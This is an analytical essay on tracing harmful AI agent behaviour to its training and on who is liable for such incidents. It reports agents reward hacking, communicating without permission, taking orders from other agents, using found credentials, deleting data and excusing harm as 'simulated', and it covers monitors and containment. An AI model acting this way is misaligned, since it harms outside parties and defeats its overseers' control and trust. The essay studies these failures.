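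In Anthropic's simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The two newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that recent Anthropic models often suspect that someone is testing their alignment, whereas Mythos 5 wrote about this in only 2% of runs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising the test.

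Because of these problems, an investigator should rely most on what a model does when a single fact changes. For PocketOS, the investigator would rebuild the staging task, run the agent many times, and tell it in half the runs that the volume also holds live data. If the agent deletes the volume about as often in both halves, its mistaken premise did not cause the deletion.

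## Can the behaviour be traced to something in training?

Replays can show what drives a model in one situation, but not how the model came to behave that way. An investigator who reran the PocketOS task might establish that the agent uses any password it finds, but still not know whether its training had rewarded that habit. If investigators can trace a harmful tendency to a particular reward or set of training tasks, the tendency looks like a defect in the training or a design choice by the people who set it up. If they cannot, a description of what the agent pursues may be the best account available.

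### How training can strengthen a shortcut

Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text. Much of an agent's later skill comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and a grader, usually a program or another model, scores each attempt. In its simplest form, the training procedure then makes this adjustment:

change in weights = step size × (reward − average reward) × direction that makes this attempt more likely

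Training makes an attempt more likely if it scores above average and less likely if it scores below. The grader often checks only the result, and the reward applies to the whole attempt. If an agent cheats and passes, training therefore strengthens every step of the attempt, including any reasoning the agent used to justify cheating.

OpenAI found a clear example when it searched its training records after the attack on Hugging Face. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a flaw in the setup that gave it access to the original. In its reasoning trace, it considered whether this was a "grading integrity issue" and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." It then copied the original and earned the reward.

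Training can quickly make a rare shortcut more common. In a simplified example, an agent tries a shortcut in one attempt out of 1,000. The shortcut earns the reward 90% of the time, and honest work earns it 10% of the time. If the agent's attempts in each round have the same mix of shortcuts and honest work as the rewarded attempts from the round before, the odds of a shortcut rise ninefold each round.

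| Rounds of training | Shortcuts if honest work succeeds 45% of the time | If it succeeds 10% of the time | If it never succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 42% | 100% |
| 5 | 3% | 98% | 100% |

Real training takes much smaller steps and mixes many kinds of task, so the change is slower and less complete. But the comparison between the columns holds more generally. The harder a task is to do honestly, the more each reward reinforces the shortcut, and if the task is impossible, only a shortcut can be rewarded.

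By the same arithmetic, a grader must catch enough shortcuts that they earn less reward on average than honest work. When honest work succeeds 10% of the time, the grader has to catch more than 89% of the shortcuts that would otherwise pass. When it succeeds 1% of the time, the grader has to catch about 99%. On an impossible task, the grader has to catch all of them, unless it also rewards the agent for stopping.

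Developers try to remove impossible tasks from training, but some remain. OpenAI attributes this to unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations, in training runs too large for anyone to check every problem. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned the reward.

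A trick that an agent learns on one website can change how it approaches other tasks, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. An agent that has often earned rewards by searching its surroundings for tools it wasn't meant to use may do the same in a security test. This spread to new situations, called generalisation, makes training useful but is also the hardest part to trace.

### What OpenAI found in its training runs

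OpenAI looked for the origins of its four patterns of misalignment in the training of the research model that did most of the damage.

| Pattern | What agents did in July | What OpenAI found in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Tried to satisfy the scorer without solving the task as intended | Complex cheating became more common during a contributing run, and some of it earned rewards |
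| Persistence on seemingly impossible tasks | Rarely gave up, and turned to riskier methods | Agents looked for unintended tools when the expected ones failed |
| Unauthorised communication | Built a new message board | Rare cases of agents collaborating without permission; the serious ones rose sharply |
| Taking goals from other agents | Acted on other agents' instructions | No rate reported |

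The findings on communication are the most detailed. On 12 May, an agent in training that needed a missing protein database file left a note on a shared server asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI found other cases in which an agent had left a note for itself, and a second agent came across it and realised there were other agents. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat during the run OpenAI examined, but the rate of serious cases rose, such as agents sharing data that OpenAI had not meant them to share.

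OpenAI believes this behaviour began when models generalised from a legitimate skill. It trains models to work in teams with an official collaboration tool, and some agents apparently learned that working together is useful even when they don't have the tool.

The fourth pattern has the least evidence from training. The clearest example comes from the July attack, when an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. OpenAI concludes that its agents do not consistently distrust goals that other agents pass on. Training may not have taught them to, and that would be harder to find in training records than a reward for bad behaviour.

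### Which of these findings are correlations

The training records show that some agents cheated and that OpenAI's graders rewarded them for it, but not that those rewards caused the attack. OpenAI writes only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to the model's behaviour in the evaluation.

The rates could have risen because rewards were strengthening the behaviour, but there are other possible explanations. Models also become more capable during training, so a later version may get further with attempts that an earlier one would have abandoned. The opportunities changed too, since agents discovered the first message board in May, while research models were in training, and more messages on a shared server would give later agents more to find and answer. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without rewarding the shortcuts.

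OpenAI also tuned its monitor after the fact to recognise what had happened in July. This should not by itself create an upward trend if OpenAI used the same monitor for the whole run. But it does make the rates hard to compare with earlier measurements, and the monitor may miss causes that look very different from the July incident.

The figures on unsolved tasks are also correlations, though very strong ones. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. Agents stuck on a task have a reason to look for help, so a causal link is plausible. But they also work longer, which gives them more time to find the board.

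An agent that works for longer is more likely to find the board, even if nothing else about the agent changes. If an agent has a 2% chance of finding it in each hour of work, about 10% of agents will have found it after five hours and 64% after 50. The link OpenAI found between reasoning effort and joining the board could therefore mean that long reasoning makes an agent more willing to break limits, or only that it gives the agent more chances to do so. To test which is true, researchers could give agents the same amount of time on solvable and unsolvable versions of a task, and show all of them the board at the same moment.

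The closest thing to a causal test comes from Anthropic, a competitor, which built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. Agents in the simulation had an impossible task and could find notes from other agents explaining what to do. None of the eight production models Anthropic tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. But a variant of one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had trained on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

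The ordinary Opus 4.8 never attacked, so the added training almost certainly caused the attacks. This shows that rewarding shortcuts can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it did so at OpenAI. Anthropic deliberately encouraged cheating in a different model, whereas OpenAI was trying to remove cheating.

### Anthropic's search for a root cause

Anthropic had less success with its own incidents. It found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning and does not know why the problem was so severe in this model.

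It first measured the behaviour across models. The researchers wrote 12 simulated scenarios designed to elicit this reasoning, ran each five times per model, and had another model grade the bias from 1 (best) to 10. They also tested checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training.

| Model | Average bias score |
|---|---|
| Most older models, from Claude 4 to Opus 4.8 | About 4.5 to 5.9 |
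| Mythos Preview | 2.4 |
| Mythos 5 | About 4 |
| Opus 5, early in reinforcement learning | 4.4 |
| Opus 5, late in reinforcement learning | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 |

Most of the older models scored worse than Mythos 5 on this test. Two of them, Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6, had also attacked real systems, but Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5's conduct. The scenarios may therefore miss whatever was unusual about Mythos 5. If so, finding what causes high scores on this test may not explain what caused its incident.

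The researchers then used AI classifiers to search the training records for attempts in which the model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and broke it. Such attempts were fairly common but mild. For Mythos 5, they fell from 3.4% of attempts early in reinforcement learning to 2.0% late in it. In about 42% of the flagged attempts, the model's excuse was that the tests would not check. Only 0.5% involved the excuse Mythos 5 used in the incident, that the situation wasn't real.

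A separate search for that excuse found that in about 0.025% of its training attempts (one in 4,000), Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the website or application was simulated. In one case, it had no credit card of its own and used a colleague's to buy a ticket, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Most of these attempts involved computer tasks where a flaw made the intended solution unavailable.

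The model was right that these websites were fake, and Anthropic suggests that so much practice in simulations may incline its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. But on the tasks where the excuse was most common, its rate fell during training from 0.65% to 0.14%. Opus 5 finished its own training at 0.21%, slightly higher than Mythos 5, yet behaved far better in later tests. If the excuse in training led directly to the behaviour, one would expect Opus 5 to have behaved worse.

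Anthropic concludes from the falling and flat rates that its training does not appear to encourage biased reasoning. That is reasonable for the period it measured. However, a model could have picked up the tendency before reinforcement learning began, and rewards could sustain it without making it more common. A rare but severe case could also influence the model without showing up in an average over all attempts.

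### The training tasks that Anthropic removed

Anthropic has better evidence about what reduces biased reasoning. Some of its training tasks, which it calls alignment environments, teach a model to respect limits. In one kind, the researchers use a legitimate obstacle to make an ordinary task impossible. The model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. This reverses the incentive in the last column of the shortcut table, where only cheating could earn a reward.

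Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained the first on early examples of these alignment tasks. For the second, it left them out and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and there was also weak evidence that the alignment tasks made models lazy, so Anthropic released the second version.

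Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake that "likely did contribute" to the model's unusual misalignment. Comparing the two versions cannot prove this on its own, because Anthropic changed the treatment of clarifying questions at the same time. A model that has learned not to ask might also be more likely to assume it has permission.

In a later, more informative experiment, the researchers took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training, which had an average bias score of 5.2, and continued training it with a wider set of alignment tasks. The resulting model scored 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This supports Anthropic's hypothesis that newer models do better because of better training tasks, but it doesn't show where the bias came from.

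Deciding whether there was a design choice may not require knowing where the bias came from, though. Anthropic chose between a version with the tasks and a version without them. If the tasks would have made the attack less likely, Anthropic had an alternative. Whether it should have known this at the time is a separate question, since its own tests showed only a small difference.

Finding an origin would not settle the classification either. The flaw that let an agent copy the software library was a defect in the training setup, because OpenAI had meant to keep the original hidden. Rewarding the result without checking the method was a design choice. If unauthorised communication came from training in teamwork, the cause was a useful skill that agents applied more widely than anyone wanted, and it might be hard to say what OpenAI should have done differently before it saw the first signs.

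Describing the agent's aims is useful even when the complete history of its training is known. Someone who knew every task that had rewarded a shortcut would still need to say what the model had learned from them, and "it looks for any route that satisfies the grader" is a short answer. When nobody can find the history, as with Mythos 5, such a description may be all that investigators have. It can help them predict what the model will do next, but it does not explain where the tendency came from.

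### Methods for establishing a cause

Investigators have four main ways to connect a model's behaviour to its training.

| Method | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying training records | How often the behaviour occurred, and whether it earned rewards | A rise may have another cause, and the search can miss motives the model did not write down |
| Comparing checkpoints | When the tendency appeared or faded | Many things change between two checkpoints |
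| Retraining with some data removed | Whether that data made a difference | Other data may teach the same thing |
| Tracing influence to examples | Which training examples probably contributed most to an action | The estimates are approximate, and the influence may be spread over thousands of examples |

Retraining, which researchers call ablation, gives the strongest evidence because it changes only the suspected cause. But a full training run for a leading model takes enormous computing power. Anthropic reduced the computing power needed by starting from a checkpoint. Researchers can also retrain a smaller model, but it may never show the behaviour they want to explain.

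Even a well-run ablation can miss a real cause. Suppose two sets of flawed tasks both teach an agent to hunt for passwords, and either set alone would be enough. Removing just one set wouldn't change the behaviour, so an investigator who only tested each removal separately would wrongly conclude that neither set mattered. Models trained the same way can also differ somewhat by chance, so comparing one retrained model with one original may not be enough.

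Influence tracing estimates, without retraining the model, how the likelihood of a harmful action would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less. For each example, researchers calculate the direction in which it pushed the model's weights. They compare this with the direction that would make the harmful action more likely, allowing for how sensitive the model is to changes in each direction. Examples that pushed the same way get a high score.

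Tracing behaviour to individual training examples works less well for reinforcement learning than for training on a fixed collection of text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and what it learns from them changes what it tries next. Without the first agent's note about the protein file, for example, later agents might have had nothing to answer, and many of the later training examples would not exist. A score for that one attempt would miss most of its effect, which came through those later examples.

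### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Before tracing a harmful action back to training, investigators have to find where the run went wrong, which can be difficult when several agents share the work. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this, built from records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed.

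The best of the original methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. Later that year, *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) reported finding the right step in about 47% of cases with automatically generated teams of agents and about 29% of cases with human-designed teams. Its method has a model work out what would have happened if a given step had been different. These results predate the 2026 models, so they are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

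The benchmark's task is also simpler than a real inquiry, because it assumes that each failure has one decisive step. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, and correcting any one agent's mistake might have changed very little. Even if a tool found the decisive step, that would not explain why the model took it.

### What outside investigators need

Normally only the developer has the training records, so outsiders cannot use most of these methods without its help. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents (summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned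 remedies would address its causes.

To answer these questions, METR thinks they would need to be able to:

- run every model involved, and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct what happened;
- interview staff;
- run classifiers over the training data, for example to count similar incidents;
- ideally, have parts of the training data removed to see what changes.

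A full investigation could take weeks or months. METR's inquiry at OpenAI was much more limited, since its researchers could not run the research model or look into the earlier incidents from training. According to Redwood Research, the researchers also did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not tasked with checking its claims. The evidence that rates rose during training therefore comes from OpenAI's own analysis.

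The agreement on Anthropic's incidents is broader. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, and Anthropic has promised access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. That should make it easier to check the account of how Anthropic chose between the two versions of Mythos 5.

Some evaluators want access before anything goes wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development. It proposes that outside evaluators work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo is trying to become such an evaluator, so it would benefit if companies adopted the proposal, but the dates support its argument, since agents were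 leaving each other messages in training two months before the attack.

Outsiders can also compare companies better than any single developer can. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents at several major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that agents routinely deceived or overreached on hard tasks. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a persistent problem that isn't specific to one company.

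If he is right, a single bad dataset is an unlikely explanation. A more plausible one is something the companies have in common, such as rewarding agents for finished tasks when some of the tasks cannot be finished honestly. The comparison cannot prove this, because the companies' methods share many other features. But investigators could test it by training otherwise similar models with and without a reward for stopping.

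## Does calling it a decision shift blame from the developer?

The developer's role is clear when investigators can trace a harmful tendency to a reward in training. Otherwise, "the agent decided to do it" may be the best explanation available, but critics suspect that companies like it for other reasons. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, calls this vocabulary "suspiciously convenient" because calling a system "rogue" doesn't explain how it got the power to do harm. Brinsa himself writes that the agent at PocketOS "decided on its own" to fix a credential problem, but he still expects people to answer for such incidents.

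The security technologist Bruce Schneier shows how both can be true. In *AI and Liability* (2026), he argues that an AI agent is the agent of whoever deploys it, and that the law should treat it as one. A company has to honour contracts that its human agents sign in its name. If using an AI removed that duty, companies would have a reason to replace people just to escape liability.

The critics worry mostly about what the public will believe, while Schneier writes about what courts should do. The evidence on these two questions differs.

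### How people blame an AI that chooses for itself

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with people in the UK and the US. The first had 50 participants and the others about 160 each. Participants read a short story about a person, an AI and the hacking of accounts at a fictional bank. The AI did the hacking in every experiment except the third. Participants rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how far it had caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They could therefore blame one party more without blaming another less.

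The second experiment varied how much the AI chose for itself.

| What happened in the story | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to get money by hacking the bank | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The user only talked about his plans, and the AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

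Participants blamed the user much less when the AI chose the method. But the user was malicious in the first story and not in the second, so some of the drop would have happened whoever did the hacking. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. Participants still gave the user about half the maximum blame when he had asked for nothing.

In the third experiment, the AI and the human swapped roles. When an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack the bank, the person got a blame rating of 94. The AI had got 74 for the same choice. People apparently treat an AI's choice as a real one, but as less blameworthy than a human's.

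The fourth experiment is the most relevant because it added the AI's developer. In one story, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. A malicious user then ordered the attack. In the other story, the developer had skipped the tests, and the AI chose to hack without being told to. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both stories, and the developer's ratings did not differ significantly between the two. Compared with the second experiment, adding the developer hardly changed the ratings of the AI but lowered those of the user.

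The developer did not get noticeably less blame when the AI chose for itself, which is some evidence against the critics but isn't conclusive. The malicious user may have drawn some blame away from the developer in the first story, which would hide a similar effect of the AI's choice in the second. The groups of about 80 people each were also too small to detect a slight difference reliably.

Carro and Lagnado changed the facts of the story, not just the wording. To test the effect of the word "decision" directly, researchers would have to give two groups the same facts, write "the agent decided" for one and "the software malfunctioned" for the other, and compare how much each group blamed the developer.

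The fifth experiment suggests that technical language can also dilute blame. Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the method, the user's blame rating was 28, compared with 50 when the story had presented the AI as a single thing. A company might also receive less blame if it answers questions about an incident with a diagram of the AI's components, though this experiment included no developer.

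Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (2024) gives the critics better support. As Carro and Lagnado summarise it, Joo found that people who see a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the human involved less accountable. A decision, as defined here, doesn't require that kind of mind, but newspaper readers have no reason to know the definition. Words such as "rogue" and "confession" seem more likely to suggest a mind than a plain statement of what the agent was trying to do.

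### From survey answers to verdicts

Carro and Lagnado studied these intuitions partly because legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. Jurors have intuitions too, and they often have to decide what a company should have foreseen. But unlike jurors, the participants read only a few paragraphs in which investigations had already confirmed the facts, heard no opposing lawyers and did not discuss the case with anyone. Their answers also had no consequences for anyone.

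It is also easier to meet the legal test of causation than to be rated a major cause. In the first experiment, participants rated the user only 42 out of 100 as a cause. But they put the likelihood of the losses without him at 38 out of 100 on average. On that estimate, the losses would probably not have happened without his request, which makes the request a but-for cause even though the AI seemed more important.

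The biggest difference is that a court cannot make the AI pay. The blame ratings in the middle row of the table were not meant as shares, but suppose, for illustration, that a jury divided a loss of $100,000 in proportion to them. The user would owe about $40,000 and the AI would owe the other $60,000, which nobody could collect from it. Blaming the AI would therefore leave the victim $60,000 short unless the court assigned that amount to a company.

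### What courts have done with the excuse

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected an almost pure form of the excuse in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. As the tribunal understood it, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

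The case was a simple one about misleading a customer, and it does not bind American courts, as *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, a commentary from the law firm Jones Walker, points out (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026). The case also concerned a deployer, so the tribunal did not need to consider whether the chatbot's developer should have paid.

Schneier describes a German case from June 2026 in which Google was both developer and deployer. The court held the company liable for false statements in the AI summaries shown with its search results. Google argued that users could check the answers and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities", so it did not matter that no employee had written them.

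Schneier estimates some 16,000 faulty summaries a second, based on a reported error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true figure must be lower. But even if it were much lower, it would be hard to treat each error as the AI's own isolated act.

The defendant in *Mobley v. Workday* argued for the opposite description. Derek Mobley claimed that Workday's software, which employers use to screen job applicants, had rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disabilities. Workday answered that it only supplied a tool and that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024, a federal court in California let much of the case go ahead. The court accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent under anti-discrimination law, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software took part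 in hiring decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. The claim would have been much weaker if the software had only sorted applicants, as a spreadsheet does.

The "agent" in that ruling is Workday, a company that can pay damages, not its software. The court had not found that any discrimination took place. Still, describing the software as making decisions brought Workday into the case, which it had tried to get out of by calling the software a tool.

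### What California's statute leaves open

California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, bars defendants in civil cases from using an AI's autonomy as a defence, which turns the result in *Moffatt* into a general rule. But Lee and colleagues stress that the law is narrow. It does not create strict liability, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (the victim's or another party's share of the blame).

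The developer could therefore still use the agent's independence as evidence. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's database after passing 50,000 tests without doing anything similar. The developer cannot defend itself simply by arguing that the agent acted alone, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion and that the customer was careless to leave a powerful token where the agent could find it. Courts will have to decide when evidence about foreseeability amounts to the forbidden defence.

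The victim could fairly reply to the first argument that 50,000 tests without a failure show only, with about 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below roughly 3 in 50,000. That still allows up to 60 deletions per million tasks, so a developer with many customers could not rule out a deletion.

### The FTC and the idea of a tool

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he accused companies of using human-like language about agents to avoid liability, and said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ferguson compared an agent to a tool that carries out a person's instruction, and argued that people would not see the tool as the problem.

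Five days later, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the inquiry had opened that summer. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) calls it the first official American regulatory action on rogue agents. A senior official told Reuters that the FTC would demand information and compel testimony from executives, including at METR, which had investigated OpenAI's incident. Ferguson's remarks and an open inquiry are not a rule, and no court has yet ruled on his view.

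His comparison works well if "instruction" is read broadly, since OpenAI told its agents to solve hacking tasks and they attacked Hugging Face to pass. But Ferguson seems to have meant more than this. According to the training company Future Prep's account of the event, he claimed that audit trails had shown the systems carrying out the instructions someone gave them (Hennis (2026), *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*). The records from the summer do not support that claim. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that they did not have permission to attack Hugging Face, and in AISI's replays Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite an explicit order not to.

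If a company were liable only for what it told its agent to do, it would have a defence when the agent disobeyed. An employer has no such defence when a delivery driver speeds against orders. So when an agent goes beyond its instructions, calling the act a decision that the company must answer for is harder on the company than calling the agent a tool.

Treating an AI agent as a tool also suggests that responsibility moves to the customer once the product is on sale, because the customer then gives the instructions. In the 2026 tests, the developers and testers gave them, and Ferguson suggested that developers who do so should be liable for any harm. In 2024, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He objected to treating a tool as illegal because someone might use it for fraud. Both positions consistently place responsibility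 on whoever uses the tool. By that reasoning, Crane, who gave the agent at PocketOS its task, looks more responsible than Anthropic or Cursor.

### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that the human operator nearest an automated system can end up taking the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

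A March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, fits the pattern. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had assigned her alone to monitor a car that rarely required intervention, and had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

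Approval steps could do the same to people who use agents. Suppose an agent asks an employee for approval 200 times a day, and one request in 10,000 would delete something important. The employee will meet a dangerous request about once every 50 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. If she approves it, the log will record that a human authorised the deletion.

Hennis describes a similar case, in which a sales team lets an agent merge duplicate customer records and it merges two that were not duplicates. He holds the developer responsible for any fault in the merging, and the team responsible for granting access without a review step. He also writes that liability "follows control", which is a better principle than assigning liability to whoever gave the instruction, because that person may control very little beyond it.

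Of the three categories, design choice best protects the person closest to the action from blame, provided that investigators look at everyone's choices. They would ask who decided how often the employee had to approve something, how clearly the request described the risk, and whether anyone could realistically have noticed the harmful request. The answers usually point to her employer or the software's maker. If investigators look only for the easiest choice to find, they will still look no further than her click, much as online commenters looked no further than Crane.

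The defect view also helps because the European directive does not let a manufacturer pay a victim less by blaming a third party, such as a careless user. It helps less if the careless user is also the victim. Calling the incident the agent's decision protects an employee, because her employer would have to pay, but it does less for a small deployer such as PocketOS, which would be the employer.

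In Carro and Lagnado's fourth experiment, participants judged the user less harshly once they knew what the developer had done. An incident report that leaves out the developer's testing and release decisions may therefore be unfair to the user, whatever it calls the agent's action.

### When the word moves blame

Calling a harmful action a decision matters most where liability depends on somebody's intent. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that agents' actions are not independent of their creators, but that civil and criminal hacking laws are badly suited to reaching them. If the break-in was the agent's decision and no human intended it, a prosecutor may have nobody to charge. A bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would change that by making developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms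 should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

Calling the action a decision shifts much less blame in ordinary civil claims, because the claimant is suing a company for its own carelessness, its product or the conduct of its business. It can even shift blame towards the developer. In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mostly to the test setup, which left part of the responsibility with Irregular, the firm that had built the tests. In September, it put more weight on the model's own misalignment. Irregular had no part in training the model, so the second explanation left Anthropic with a larger share of the responsibility, even though it sounded more like blaming the AI.

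## What each category leads developers to do

Anthropic published its September explanation even though the explanation left it with more of the responsibility. Other companies may hesitate to do so if how they classify an incident affects what they owe. Liability also influences what companies do before anything goes wrong. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes the usual argument that the prospect of paying for harm gives companies a financial reason to find risks and build protections before release.

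Developers' incentives depend on which liability rule applies. A design choice best fits negligence, a defect best fits strict liability (at least under the EU directive), and a decision best fits vicarious liability.

### Taking care and doing less

The economist Steven Shavell explained the main difference between negligence and strict liability in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980). A company can reduce accidents by taking more care during a risky activity or by doing it less often. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing, so it has a reason to be careful but no reason to do the activity less often. For example, courts ask how carefully someone drove but seldom ask whether the trip was worth making. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was, so it has to consider both how much care to take and how often to do the activity.

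In the earlier example of the Hand formula, an agent carrying out a million tasks a year caused 50 cents of harm a task, and leaving out a 60-cent approval step was not negligent. If the developer earns 30 cents a task before paying for any harm, then under negligence it makes $300,000 a year and keeps deploying the agent, while the victims lose $500,000. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm and would lose 20 cents a task, so it would stop deploying the agent.

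The developer would not have to stop if customers would pay at least 20 cents more per task. It could also look for a cheaper precaution. Asking for approval only when the user cannot undo an action would cost an average of 1.2 cents a task and, in the example, still prevent 90% of the errors. The table shows what the developer would earn per task if nobody had thought of this selective approval before.

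| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 30 cents | −20 cents |
| Approval for every task | −30 cents | −35 cents |
| Approval only for actions the user cannot undo | 28.8 cents | 23.8 cents |

Inventing the selective step would cost the developer 1.2 cents a task under negligence, but would turn a loss into a profit under strict liability. An essay in Noema magazine makes a related complaint about current American law, which it says holds AI developers liable only for omitting well-established precautions. If so, developers have little reason to look for new ones.

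Under vicarious liability, the company pays only for errors that would have been wrongs if a person had made them. If half of the agent's errors meet that test, a developer that counts as the employer pays 25 cents a task, keeps 5 cents and continues. If all of them do, it stops, as it would under strict liability.

Shavell also distinguished customers from strangers. Customers who know that an agent will cost them 50 cents a task in expected losses will pay 50 cents less for it, so the developer earns less even if it never pays compensation. But Crane did not know the risk he was taking, and Hugging Face was not a customer, so it had no chance to refuse the agent. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest when an agent harms outsiders, or customers who cannot judge the risk. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care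 cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

### What the calculation assumes

The developer in the example continues if it expects victims to recover less than 60% of their losses, because it would then pay less than 30 cents a task. Victims may recover less than that because the law excludes some losses, as the EU directive does with damage to data used for work, or because they cannot prove which agent caused the harm.

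The developer must also be able to pay for the harm. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets runs a one-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can lose only its assets, so it expects to pay $10 million a year. It would refuse to spend $20 million a year on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would prevent five times that much expected harm. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI accepts that existing tort law doesn't adequately deter very large harms, but rejects the view that tort law cannot address them at all. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of the policy.

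Stopping is also not always the best outcome. Herbosch notes that a developing technology may benefit people who neither make nor use it. If each task in the example brought other people 40 cents of benefit, its total benefit would be 70 cents, more than the 50 cents of harm, but strict liability would still put an end to it. He suggests that society should sometimes bear part of the risk to encourage innovation. But he would also make developers strictly liable for harm from poor training data, because he thinks negligence liability gives them too little incentive to make AI safe.

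### Sealing the test or retraining the model

Engineers choose remedies according to their own explanation of an incident, without waiting for a court to classify it. Anthropic's changes in 2026 show how much that explanation matters.

To fix what it called a failure of operational security, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. It also built a monitor that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks any action it flags before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to similar practices, including checking before every evaluation that the environment is sealed.

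Anthropic had put these remedies in place and resumed its internal cyber evaluations by 31 August, about a month after it reported the incidents. But sealing a test protects outsiders only from what the model does during that test. Anthropic acknowledges that containment and monitoring "don't address why the model took such actions in the first place". A model that uses any password it finds will do the same on a customer's server, where the monitor may not be running.

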